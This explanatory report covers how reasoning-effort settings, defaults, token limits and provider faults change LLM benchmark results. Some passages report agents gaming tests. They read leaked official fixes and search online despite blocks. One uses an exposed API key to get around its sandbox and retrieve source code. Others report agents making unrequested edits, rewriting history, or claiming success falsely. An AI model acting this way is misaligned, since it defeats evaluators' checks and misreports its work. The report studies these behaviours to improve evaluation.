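Effort affects all the text Claude produces, including the tool calls through which an agent acts. Anthropic says Claude makes fewer tool calls at lower levels and combines several operations into one. Hallie says effort changes how many files Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads, how much it verifies, and how far it gets through a task before it returns to the user. At low effort, Claude is also more likely to ask the user for missing information than to use tokens finding it. In a benchmark with no user to reply, asking could end the attempt.

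Sun, Kwon and colleagues measured some of these changes on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering in real code repositories, using the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level. As effort rose, the average number of times the agent called the model per task rose from 14.7 to 28.4. The average cost per task rose from $0.27 to $1.24, partly because each call reprocesses the whole history of the attempt.

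Agents also checked their work more at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Claude Sonnet 5 passed at both its lowest and highest effort levels, the average number of verification steps rose from 6.6 to 12.3. On tasks it failed at both levels, the average rose from 4.3 to 5.5, so the extra checks did not always help. These counts depend on Claude Sonnet 5's own labels for the steps, and each task ran only once per level.

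Some of the extra work went into looking for an existing answer. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the repository's history could contain the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh.

Switching reasoning off can also make an agent make more model calls. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort on tasks it solved at every effort level. Running it with reasoning off cost 4.6 times as much as running it at low effort.

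FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents, tested Claude Opus 4.6 on web research at low effort. The system message told the model to reason thoroughly and explained when and how to search, but the model seemed to ignore these instructions. Medium was the lowest setting at which it followed them. FutureSearch had expected low effort to limit only the depth of reasoning, which it believed was the main effect of the equivalent settings for Gemini and OpenAI models. Its account is based on the agent's logs and gives no failure rates, and Opus 4.6 is now several versions old. The contrast with OpenAI also looks weaker now, because GPT-5.6 Sol's number of model calls nearly doubled as effort increased. Still, the case shows how a low effort setting can make a capable model look careless in an agent test.

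### Why "high" is not one quantity

Each developer trains its own effort levels, and the levels have no common unit. DeepSeek's scale runs from 1 to 100, and the scale in *Beam Model Technical Report* goes to at least 512. Thinking Machines' Inkling model takes a number from 0 up to 1, with a default of 0.9. Services that offer Inkling with named levels may assign different numbers to the same names.

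The same effort level can also mean different things in different versions of a model. Anthropic warns that levels on Claude Sonnet 5.5 produce different amounts of reasoning than the same levels on Sonnet 5, and advises users to retest every level. It describes medium effort on Sonnet 5 as comparable to high effort on Sonnet 4.6.

Evaluators who don't choose a setting get the provider's default, and defaults differ widely. *Reasoning*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's documentation for its evaluation software, Inspect, lists the defaults for dozens of models. The GPT-6 models and Gemini 4 Argon default to medium, Claude Fable 5.1 and Grok 4.7 to high, and Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to max. Mistral's reasoning models default to no reasoning. A comparison "at default settings" could therefore involve one model with its reasoning switched off and another at its maximum setting.

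Defaults also change between versions. Claude Opus 5 uses high effort by default and Opus 5.5 uses medium, so a script that doesn't set the effort level will run the two models at different levels. Documentation can conflict too. UK AISI gives the default for Claude Opus 4.6 as "adaptive", while Anthropic gives it as high and points out that "adaptive" is a thinking mode, not an effort level.

Not every model lets an evaluator switch reasoning off to get a baseline without it. GPT-6 Astra returns an error if the setting is "none", though OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says that GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna accept it. With Claude Opus 5.5, Inspect leaves out the instruction to switch reasoning off, so the model reasons at its usual level. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, Inspect requests a mode that has no reasoning at the start but allows short notes between tool calls, so the run still includes some reasoning.

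Inspect accepts seven values, from none to max, and converts any that a provider does not support:

- For Gemini models, high, xhigh and max all become high.
- For Mistral's reasoning models, every value from minimal to max becomes high. An evaluator who tried all six would be running the same test six times.
- For DeepSeek models, medium becomes high and xhigh becomes max. DeepSeek's own servers treat xhigh as high, so the same word has a different effect depending on whether the request goes through Inspect.

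In Inspect, older Claude models (3.7 to 4.5) do not accept effort levels, so Inspect converts the effort level to a thinking budget, with high effort becoming 16,000 tokens. For models that need a budget, the reseller OpenRouter calculates it as a share of the output cap. High effort gets 80%, so a cap of 10,000 tokens allows 8,000 tokens of reasoning, and a cap of 100,000 allows 80,000. Raising the cap to avoid cut-off answers therefore also increases how much the model can reason.

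The choice of model and effort level can also limit other settings. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a temperature at any effort level, so if an evaluator sets one, such as zero, Inspect drops it and issues a warning.

### Prompts that lengthen or shorten reasoning

Words in the prompt can change the amount of reasoning as much as the effort setting does. The blog post *Think harder*, from the software company Raindrop, describes a test with three easy mathematics problems. At low effort, GPT-5.6 Sol used an average of 60 reasoning tokens. Adding an instruction to think hard and check its work carefully raised the average to 114, about the same as the 113 it used at high effort without the instruction.

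When Claude Opus 5 got the same instruction at low effort, its total token use rose from 424 to 704, more than the 662 it used at high effort. Its reasoning tokens rose only from 42 to 54. Most of the extra text was in the visible answer, so an evaluator who counted only reasoning tokens would have missed it.

The instruction usually had a larger effect in the user's message than in the system message. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort used 1,383 tokens with "think hard" in the user's message and 1,120 with it in the system message. This might help explain why Raindrop's prompts worked at low effort while FutureSearch's system message did not, although the models and tasks also differed. The test was very small, with only three easy problems. An extra 54 reasoning tokens nearly doubled the count in this test, but the same increase would hardly be noticeable on a problem that takes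 20,000.

Anthropic recommends adjusting the effort level before prompting for more or less reasoning, and says that the effect of such prompts depends on their exact wording. Many benchmark prompts already ask the model to think step by step or to answer briefly, so two harnesses with different prompt templates can request the same effort level and get different amounts of reasoning.

A shorter chain of thought may mean that the model reasoned more efficiently, or just that it stopped sooner. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) tried to distinguish these in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* They ran each question under two conditions, cut both chains of thought at the same number of tokens, and recorded which option the model then assigned the highest probability. If a run had already finished by that point, they used its completed reasoning. They tested all of GPQA Diamond and 500 questions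 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

In the first experiment, the open model Qwen3-14B received a prompt that stated a token limit and asked it to be concise. Its reasoning became 12% to 17% shorter, but the number in the prompt made little difference. When the stated limit rose from 512 tokens to 16,384, the median length on GPQA Diamond rose only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925. Only 1.9% of runs stayed within the 512-token limit. Accuracy at the same cut-off point hardly changed.

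A different instruction, to reason concisely and prioritize an early usable answer, worked better. On MMLU-Pro with a cut-off of 512 tokens, it raised accuracy from 59.7% to 63.5%. More runs finished before the cut-off, and the unfinished ones were also about 2.7 points more accurate. At 2,048 tokens, the gain was 1 point and could have been due to chance.

In the second experiment, Carlon and colleagues used the trained effort levels of gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. They compared each finished low-effort or medium-effort run with a high-effort run cut to the same length. The lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate. At a fixed cut-off of 512 tokens, most of the advantage came from questions where the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. When neither run had finished, the differences were small and inconsistent, so the advantage does not mean that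 the low setting produces better reasoning. High effort could be more accurate when given time to finish.

In these models, lower effort mostly makes the model commit to an answer earlier. When that answer is wrong, the model may still assign it a very high probability. In 21% to 36% of completed lower-effort runs, depending on the model, test and effort level, the model gave the correct option a probability below 1 in 10,000, compared with 0.2% to 12% of high-effort runs cut off at the same length. The study's main comparisons cover three open models and two multiple-choice tests, so the pattern may not hold for agents or newer models.

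### What an evaluator can observe

An evaluator often cannot see directly how much effort a provider applied. OpenAI hides the chain of thought but returns the number of reasoning tokens and, on request, a summary. It also reports an effort level with each response, but if a user changes the level partway through a conversation, later responses still show the original one.

The table shows three cases where the requested level differs from what the provider applies or reports. The Claude and DeepSeek requests go through Inspect.

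| Model | Requested effort | What the provider applies | What the evaluator can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Low, then high from partway through the conversation | High after the change | The number of reasoning tokens, an optional summary, and a reported effort level that still reads "low" |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | Medium, its default, because reasoning is always on | Whether the response contains blocks of thinking, and the number of output tokens |
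| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Medium | High, which is 75 on DeepSeek's scale of 1 to 100 | The full chain of thought, if the evaluator reruns the model from its published weights |

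## Does more reasoning effort always improve the score?

Higher effort usually raises a model's average score, sometimes by a lot, but on some tests the score levels off or falls before the top setting. In the broadest comparison, Sun, Kwon and colleagues ran eight models on four benchmarks and changed only the effort level.

More reasoning effort sometimes raises scores substantially. On the 30 mathematics problems of AIME 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 75.7% at low effort to 96.7% at xhigh. On GPQA Diamond, Thinking Machines' Inkling rose from 65.3% at low to 87.9% at max. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 3.0 and 2.1 points on the same two tests, mostly because it already scored 96.7% and 91.0% at low effort.

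The gains can be even larger on long agent tasks. Sun and colleagues also analysed published runs from DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 software-engineering tasks, with four runs of each task at each effort level. If an agent gets a second attempt after a failure, GPT-5.6 Luna solves 2.8% of the tasks at low effort and 70.6% at xhigh, while Sol solves 59.6% and 79.9%.

Scores don't always rise with reasoning effort. On Terminal-Bench, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 77.5% at low effort, 80.9% at high and 73.0% at max. Inkling did best on the same benchmark with reasoning off, scoring 42.7%, compared with 31.5% at low effort and 37.1% at max. On AIME, Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher with reasoning off (79.7%) than at low effort (72.3%), perhaps because a model that can't reason beforehand can still work through a problem in its visible answer.

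### Tasks lost at higher effort

A model's average score can rise with more reasoning effort even if the model fails some tasks it solved at lower effort. Sun and colleagues call these tasks the regression set. On GPQA Diamond, Inkling solved 21 questions at medium effort that it had failed at low effort, but failed five that it had solved, for a net gain of 16. A question counted as solved if any of four attempts was right.

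On Terminal-Bench, all eight models failed at least one task at their highest effort level that they had solved at their lowest. When GPT-5.6 Sol's effort went from high to xhigh, it failed eight tasks it had solved before and solved five it had failed, so its total fell from 76 to 73 out of 89.

It's tempting to conclude that the extra reasoning spoiled those eight tasks. But each task ran only once per level, and an agent that succeeds at a task only some of the time will often succeed in one run and fail in the next. Suppose the model has a probability p_i of solving task *i* at lower effort and q_i at higher effort, and that the two runs are independent. Then

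expected number of tasks lost = Σ p_i(1 − q_i),

expected number of tasks gained = Σ q_i(1 − p_i).

A model can fail some tasks at higher effort that it solved at lower effort, even when higher effort makes success more likely on every task. If higher effort raises the chance of success from 60% to 80% on each of 30 tasks, the model will on average solve 9.6 tasks that it failed at lower effort and fail 3.6 that it solved. If effort makes no difference and the model has an even chance of solving each of 20 tasks, it will on average solve five that it failed at lower effort and fail five that it solved.

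Sol's result looks like that second case. Between high and xhigh, eight tasks went from solved to failed and five went from failed to solved. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would happen 58% of the time, so the drop from 76 to 73 is no evidence that xhigh is worse than high for this model.

The DeepSWE runs allow a stricter check, because a task counts as lost only if all four attempts at the higher level fail. Claude Sonnet 5 still lost 12 tasks and gained seven between high and xhigh effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost three and gained two. Sun and colleagues found that these reversals occur at rates comparable to chance, and call them observed reversals rather than real decreases in ability.

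Allowing four attempts per task mostly shifts the effect of chance to harder tasks rather than removing it. If a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it has a 59% chance of solving it at least once in four attempts. Even if effort changes nothing, there is then a 24% chance that the model solves the task at one effort level and fails it at the next. Comparing the share of successful attempts on each task would show more than comparing which tasks were solved at least once.

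Another result from the same data suggests that low effort has little special advantage on the tasks that high effort loses. Sun and colleagues propose a policy they call naïve laddering, which tries a task at the lowest effort and repeats it at the highest only if a reliable check shows that the first attempt failed. On Terminal-Bench, laddering raised Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut the cost by 17.4%. However, laddering gets a second attempt and the fixed setting doesn't. On DeepSWE, they compared it with two attempts at the highest effort:

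| Model | Low, then highest if needed | Highest, then highest again if needed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 57.1% | 70.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 64.6% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.8% | 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.0% | 64.2% |
| GLM-5.2 (starts at high) | 57.5% | 61.5% |

For all five models, a low-effort attempt followed by a high-effort one (laddering) did worse than two high-effort attempts. If low effort were better on many tasks, laddering should have compared well, so most of the tasks lost at high effort probably needed only another try. Laddering is still a sensible way to save money, since it cost Sol $3.80 per task instead of $6.04.

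### Looking up existing answers

A higher score at higher effort doesn't always mean better problem-solving. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, Sol's agent read the official fix in the repository's history far more often at xhigh than at low effort. To measure the effect, Sun and colleagues built a corrected version with the same 44 tasks and grading, but removed the old history and blocked internet access except to approved sources of software packages.

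Sol's solve rate at xhigh effort fell from 77.3% in the original version to 59.1% in the corrected one. Eight tasks went from solved to failed, and none went from failed to solved. At low effort it lost only one task, going from 61.4% to 59.1%. Xhigh therefore seemed to add 16 points over low in the original version, but it added none in the corrected one. Although the restrictions blocked it, the agent kept looking for answers online on 9.1% of tasks at low effort and 68.2% at xhigh.

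In the corrected version, every model's solve rate was 11 to 30 points lower at the highest effort level tested than at the lowest level with reasoning on. The table gives both rates for each model.

| Model | Original, lowest → highest | Corrected, lowest → highest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4% → 77.3% | 59.1% → 59.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.8% → 72.7% | 50.0% → 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38.6% → 84.1% | 47.7% → 56.8% |
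| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.5% → 79.5% | 56.8% → 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 65.9% → 93.2% | 54.5% → 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.1% → 84.1% | 54.5% → 72.7% |
| Inkling | 18.2% → 65.9% | 25.0% → 54.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.9% → 70.5% | 54.5% → 43.2% |

Averaged over the eight models, the gain from higher effort shrinks from 26 points to 8. Five models still gained, so higher effort sometimes helped with real problem-solving. Each result comes from a single run of 44 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for Sol's 59.1% is 44% to 72%, so a moderate benefit for Sol could easily have gone undetected. The scoring rules also count any run that costs more than $5 as a failure, even if its fix works, and this penalises high effort more.

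*Agents on Rails* (Kryukov, Petrov and Baygeldin, 2026), published in September 2026 on the website of the web framework Ruby on Rails, tested coding agents on 20 feature requests for an application called Fizzy, with three attempts at each. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash succeeded in 7 of 60 runs at its default reasoning effort, high, and in 22 of 60 at max. The higher score would have put it second among the models tested at maximum effort.

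Kryukov and colleagues then read the logs. The agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, but the harness had exposed the key for contacting the agent's own model. In 22 of the 60 runs at max, the agent used this key to query another company's web-search model for Fizzy's source code, 604 times in all. Those runs accounted for 14 of the 22 successes at max. After they blocked access to the key and tightened the sandbox, the model again succeeded in 7 runs at the default but in only 10 at max, so the apparent benefit of maximum effort fell from 15 extra successes to 3.

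A check of all 2,300 recorded runs found no other model that had tried this. The case is extreme, but it fits the SWE-Bench Pro result, since more effort gives an agent more chances to find any shortcut the harness allows.

### Tests where effort helps less

The benefit of more effort also depends on what the test requires. In *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked agents to construct an input that makes a real program follow a particular branch of its code. In one version the agent could check how close each attempt had come, and in the other it had to work from the source code alone. They ran GLM-5.1 once on each of the 60 tasks at three effort levels.

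| Effort | Solved with feedback | Solved without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 15 (25.0%) | 4 (6.7%) |
| Medium | 17 (28.3%) | 2 (3.3%) |
| High | 23 (38.3%) | 11 (18.3%) |

Without feedback, the score fell by two tasks between low and medium effort. Shi and colleagues conclude from this that the benefit of effort is not steady, but two tasks are too few to mean much. From low to high effort, the score rose by eight tasks with feedback and seven without. Each gain is only about 1.6 to 2 standard errors, so the two are more convincing together than alone. Feedback mattered more than effort in this test, since the agent did better at low effort with feedback than at high effort without it.

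With feedback, high effort seems to have helped the agent work out the exact input more than it helped it reach the right function. The number of failed attempts that never reached the function went from 13 at low effort to 14 at high, while the number that reached it but didn't meet the condition for the branch fell from 32 to 23.

More reasoning effort helped less in tests where the model mainly needed information. FutureSearch's *Higher effort settings in LLMs can reduce accuracy* reports scores on more than 150 web research tasks, such as finding a dataset or checking a fact.

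| Model | Score at low effort | Score at high effort | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.9% | 54.8% | $0.31 → $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 55.0% | $0.24 → $0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.9% | 47.9% | $0.05 → $0.14 |
| GPT-5 | 49.6% | 48.1% | $0.25 → $0.39 |

The data don't fully support the headline. With 150 tasks and scores near 50%, the standard error of one score is about 4 points if each task is marked right or wrong. Comparing the same tasks at both effort levels reduces the uncertainty, but differences of 2 points or less, in both directions, are still weak evidence that more effort lowers scores. The evidence for the extra cost is much clearer. All four models are also several versions old.

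FutureSearch suggests that at high effort a model second-guesses good findings, pursues marginal sources and over-qualifies simple answers, but it doesn't report how often any of this happened. Its more general point, that longer thinking can't make up for information the model hasn't found, is plausible and is consistent with a study of models without web access. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models to estimate 400 statistics, such as the share of Americans with a certain health condition. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 70.6% at low effort to 37.3% at high effort, but Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23%, and there was no significant trend across all the models.

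DeepSeek-Reasoner's median error rose from 5.9% at low effort to 24.2% at high effort, but comparing the two figures is misleading because the model answered far fewer questions at low effort. It was limited to 2,000 reasoning tokens at that setting and gave no usable answer to 88.8% of the questions. The 5.9% covers only the questions it did answer, which were probably the easier ones. At high effort, it answered every question.

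### Claude Opus 5 on different tests

Even for a single model, the best effort level depends on the test. On Cognition's coding benchmark FrontierCode 1.1, Claude Opus 5 did best at medium effort, scoring 53.4 on the main set of 100 tasks, according to Cognition's leaderboard data as listed in LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main*. Its successor, Opus 5.5, also scored highest at medium, with 54.6, while GPT-6 Astra did best at max, with 53.3.

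On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis's test of office work, the same Opus 5 kept improving up to the top setting. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* gives its Elo rating as 1470 at medium and 1720 at max. Elo ratings rank players or models by who wins in head-to-head comparisons. On the usual chess scale, a 250-point lead means winning about 81% of the time.

Scores change less on other tests. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that raising reasoning effort from high to max increased the model's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, from 88.3% to 90.4%. On the easier ARC-AGI-1, it scored 97.5% at both levels. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports slightly lower scores at max than at xhigh on two agentic coding tests.

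*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) explains that Cognition runs each model five times at every effort level and publishes the average for the level that scored highest. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* shows the same best-level scores. This method shows each model at its best setting, but it slightly favours models with more settings. Suppose a model's five effort levels are equally good and each average has a standard error of 1.5 points from run to run. The highest of the five will on average be 1.7 points above the true score, compared with 0.8 points for a model with two levels. A lead of about a point, like that of Opus 5.5 over Astra, could therefore come from luck and the choice of the best level. For the same reason, a top score at medium effort is weaker evidence than it looks that medium is the model's best level, unless the other levels scored well below it.

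Higher effort does not lower every model's score on the benchmark. On the 50 hardest tasks in an earlier version, Claude Fable 5 rose from about 11.5% at low effort to about 31% at max, while GPT-5.5 stayed at 5% to 6% throughout, according to criticalinsights' *What FrontierCode actually tells*, which reads the figures from the published chart. Claude Opus 4.8's score dipped slightly between xhigh and max.

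### Why extra reasoning can lower a score

A model may reach the right answer during its reasoning but end with a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) call this harmful overthinking in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They distinguish it from verbose overthinking, where the model keeps reasoning but its final answer is still right. They cut each chain of thought after every line, added a phrase that forced the model to answer at once, and recorded whether that answer was correct. A case counted as harmful if any of these early answers was right and the final one was wrong.

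Researchers tested mainly small open models on questions about images. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, the model R1-VL scored 26.2% when it had to answer immediately and 52.8% after its full reasoning. It would have scored 68.5% if it had always stopped at its first correct answer, but knowing when to stop would require the answer key. On the 15.7% of questions that make up the difference, the model reached a correct answer and then changed it to a wrong one. Reasoning still doubled the model's score, so the harm was much smaller than the benefit.

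Some of those early right answers may be lucky guesses. On multiple-choice questions, a model that is only guessing will often be right at least once if its answer is checked at many points, which is also a weakness of pass@k. This method would count most of those cases as the model abandoning a right answer. Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on open-ended questions (24%) than on multiple-choice ones (11%), whereas lucky guesses should produce the opposite pattern. That is a good reply, but it doesn't show how many of the multiple-choice cases were guesses.

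The study did not vary effort levels, so it doesn't show how often this explains a drop in score at higher effort. Shortening the reasoning may not fix the problem, because methods that stop a model early cut redundant reasoning by up to half but did not reduce harmful reasoning. Caldarella and colleagues examined 4,842 harmful cases and found mostly faulty logic and misreadings of the image, with few arithmetic mistakes.

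In coding, higher effort can also lead a model to make changes nobody asked for. This can lower its score on FrontierCode, which measures whether the project's maintainers would accept the code. The benchmark's rules can limit which files an agent may edit and how many lines it may change, and a solution that breaks a rule marked as essential scores zero even if it works. The Decoder reports an example that Cheng-Yuan Lee, a developer of the benchmark, posted on X. At its lowest effort level, Opus 5 fixed a problem by changing one character. At xhigh, it made the same fix and also rewrote 34 lines of the surrounding code.

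Lee's explanation shows directly how a model can lose points by doing more, and it would fit Opus 5's peak at medium, but it rests on only one example. Counts of scope violations at each effort level would show how much of the difference they explain. FrontierCode 1.1 also gives a zero to runs that consult a published solution online, so high-effort runs could lose more points if Opus 5 searches for answers as Sol did on SWE-Bench Pro. Lee's explanation may not apply to Opus 5's small dips at max on the other two coding tests, which don't necessarily penalise extra edits. One of these is Frontier-Bench, where the scores at different effort levels average five attempts per task, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, so a small dip could be chance.

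Extra checking doesn't help if the model checks the wrong thing. On the corrected SWE-Bench Pro, all eight models in Sun and colleagues' study verified their work more at higher effort, whether they passed a task at both effort levels or failed it at both. In one Terminal-Bench task about designing DNA sequences, GPT-5.6 Sol reported at its highest effort level that its design met a numerical requirement, but according to the grader it did not. The low-effort run passed.

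Another task asked the agent to clean up a code repository. At maximum effort, GLM-5.2 did more checks but also rewrote the repository's history, which deleted a record that the grader required it to keep. The lower-effort run left the history alone and passed. This failure combines missed criteria with unrequested changes. The two may often go together, because an agent that checks its work more has more chances to find other things to fix.

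These cases show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Some supporting evidence comes from biology. In *Claude Opus 5: The System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic attributed some of the model's failures in research tasks to unproductive self-checking and over-engineering. Mowshowitz suspects that the effort level was set too high and that a competent user would have noticed and lowered it. If so, those results understate what the model could do.

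### How effort can change a ranking

Since models respond differently to effort, the choice of setting can change which model comes out ahead. Kryukov and colleagues tested 11 models on the Rails feature requests, with 60 runs per model at its default setting and, where the default was lower, another 60 at its highest. Five of the models show how different the effects can be:

| Model | Default setting | Highest setting |
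|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 of 60 (35%), medium | 32 of 60 (53%), max |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 19 of 60 (32%), high | 19 of 60 (32%), max |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 17 of 60 (28%), medium | 14 of 60 (23%), high |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 of 60 (25%), high | 19 of 60 (32%), max |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 of 60 (0%), medium | 16 of 60 (27%), max |

Between the default and highest settings, Gemini 3.8 Flash's score falls from 28% to 23%, while Claude Opus 5's rises from 25% to 32%. Which model scores higher therefore depends on the settings.

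Noise alone could explain the reversal. If the 60 runs are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference between two of these scores is about 8 points. Gemini's 3-point lead at default is well within that, and Opus 5's 8-point lead at the highest settings is only about one standard error. The gap moved by 11.7 points in Opus 5's favour between the two comparisons, and chance would produce a change at least that large, in either direction, about 30% of the time. That figure might be nearer 15% for these same 20 tickets, once the differences in difficulty between them are removed. If the two models were equally good at both settings, the leader would change between the two comparisons about half the time.

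Gemini's results are close to a rerun at the same setting. Moving to its highest setting increased its reasoning tokens per step by just 3%, compared with about 60% for Claude Opus and roughly three to eight times for OpenAI's models. Yet Gemini succeeded in three fewer runs. Kryukov and colleagues found that it kept failing at the same points on 16 of the 20 tickets, and that the three lost successes were on tickets it had previously solved in two out of three attempts. Chance usually produces this pattern, so the extra reasoning is unlikely to have hurt Gemini's performance here.

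Luna's results are much better evidence that effort can change a comparison. At default effort, Luna trailed Gemini by 17 successful runs, and at the highest settings it led by two. A two-run lead is too small to show that Luna is better, but the change from default effort is about three standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance. Luna also worked differently at the higher setting. In the logs, its typical run went from 19 steps and three minutes to 90 steps and 19 minutes, and it ran the application's tests five times as often.

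Comparing models at their "default" or "highest" setting doesn't make the comparison equal either. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 Flash run at max by default, so their scores are the same in both comparisons, while most of their rivals use more reasoning effort in the second. Costs differ even more. At max, Luna solved 16 runs and cost $29 in total, or about 49 cents per attempted run, while Fable 5.1 solved 19 and cost $1,146, or about $19 per attempted run.

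## How do token limits, serving errors and refusals lower a score?

A run that ends without an answer normally counts as wrong, even if the model could have solved the problem. A run can end this way when the model uses up its tokens on reasoning, the request times out, the provider returns an empty reply, or a safety system blocks the request. Running out of tokens or time is more common at high effort settings and on hard questions, so it can cancel out the benefit of extra reasoning.

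Suppose a model at high effort correctly answers 80% of the questions it completes, but 15% of its runs hit the token limit and score zero. Its overall score is

0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68,

or 68%. At medium effort, it gets 76% of the completed questions right and only 2% of its runs hit the limit, so it scores 74.5%. More effort therefore seems to lower the score by 6.5 points.

With enough tokens, the model would score between 68% and 83% at high effort, depending on how many of the unfinished runs ended in right answers. The 80% figure may be too high because it leaves out the unfinished questions, which are probably harder than average. High effort could be better or worse than medium, and the evaluator would have to rerun the test with a higher limit to find out.

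### Why long reasoning fails more often

Truncation means cutting off a reply when it reaches a token limit. Even a one-letter answer can need a high limit. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120B needs more than 32,000 tokens to run properly on GPQA Diamond, where every answer is A, B, C or D.

At maximum effort, even a limit of 256,000 tokens per attempt can be too low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 5 describes a test with that limit on the six problems of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. When an attempt used all its tokens, Anthropic tried again at lower effort. All 24 solutions were correct, but one came from such a retry, so the model didn't achieve the perfect score at maximum effort alone.

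A time limit also caps the number of tokens a model can produce, and the cap is lower on slower providers. Among the 17 providers that Artificial Analysis lists for Kimi K3, the fastest produces 473 tokens per second and the slowest about 47. If an evaluator allows ten minutes per reply, the fastest provider has time for about 284,000 tokens and the slowest for about 28,000. ARC Prize Foundation's *Official Testing Policy* notes that timeouts and failed retries are more common at higher reasoning levels. If the foundation can't reliably complete testing at a reasoning level, it may leave the result unpublished and explain why.

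For agents, one failed request can also end a long run. In the Ruby on Rails tests, a typical GPT-5.6 Luna run took 19 steps at default effort and 90 at max. If each step had a 1 in 200 chance of a failure that ended the run, a 19-step run would fail this way 9% of the time and a 90-step run 36% of the time.

Raising the limit doesn't help when a model repeats part of its text over and over until it reaches the limit, which Epoch AI calls a doom loop. A higher limit only makes the failed reply longer and more expensive.

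### Epoch AI's provider experiment

To test how much these problems depend on the provider, Epoch AI ran five open models on GPQA Diamond through different providers and kept everything else the same. The models, all from 2025, were gpt-oss-120B (at all three effort levels), GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B-A22B Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking and Kimi K2 0905 Instruct. Epoch AI also ran the retail part of tau-bench, in which an agent serves a simulated customer, with GLM-4.6 in both roles.

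When Epoch AI ran GPQA Diamond through different providers, the harness retried a failed request up to three times and then marked the question wrong, so repeated failures could lower a provider's score. To save money, Epoch AI averaged four runs per provider instead of the usual 8 to 32. For a model that scores about 77%, two such averages could differ by about 3 points by chance.

Scores differed between providers for every model, though by more for some models than others. The logs showed several kinds of failure:

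- Some providers refused requests because they had received too many. This happened mostly with GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter, and it lowered the scores of the affected providers substantially.
- AtlasCloud, Mancer and Fireworks (through OpenRouter) returned some replies that were empty or stopped early, although the model had not reached its token limit.
- SiliconFlow, Friendly and Cerebras cut replies off at a lower limit than they advertised, even when the request asked for more.
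- A few requests ran past the ten-minute time limit.
- A few replies ended in doom loops.

Epoch AI left out providers whose limits were too low to test a model fairly. For gpt-oss-120B, these included Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras.

The Amazon Bedrock fault, which made gpt-oss-120B perform the same at all three effort levels, was harder to notice. The requests succeeded and the model gave ordinary answers, so an evaluator who looked only for errors might have concluded that effort makes no difference to this model.

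Such problems still appear in newer tests. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared providers' versions of three open models with reference copies that it ran itself, using the official weights and the developers' recommended settings. For GLM-5.2, the providers with the tightest output limits got at most half the reference copy's score on 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Some providers of gpt-oss-120B produced far fewer reasoning tokens than the reference at the same effort setting. However, most providers of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error.

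These gaps are probably larger than they would be on an ordinary benchmark. According to the *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology*, Artificial Analysis chose a larger share of hard questions. It also runs each provider at the highest reasoning mode and output length that provider supports, and a low limit reduces scores the most at those settings.

### Compressed weights and faulty templates

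Two providers can serve the same open model without errors and still get different results. One reason is quantization, a form of compression that stores each of the model's weights in fewer bits so that the model needs less memory and runs faster. This makes the weights less exact, because a 4-bit number can take only 16 values, while a 16-bit number can take about 65,000. The rounding errors are small, but over a long chain of thought they can lead to a wrong answer.

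Compressing a model's weights further than its developer intended can lower its score, but low precision is not itself a fault. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B with most of its weights in a 4-bit format, and Artificial Analysis uses that format in its reference copy.

A serving problem may explain an extreme result from August 2025. Simon Willison, a software developer, discussed a chart from Artificial Analysis in which one open model scored 93.3% at several providers, 80.0% at Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at CompactifAI. CompactifAI sells highly compressed models and advertises that they keep their original accuracy. Compression seems the likely cause of its low score, but the scores alone don't rule out another fault in its set-up.

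The chat template can also change a score. A language model receives a single stretch of text, so software uses the template to combine the instructions, earlier messages and list of tools, with markers that show who is speaking. If the template's layout differs from the one used in training, the model may take the wrong next step.

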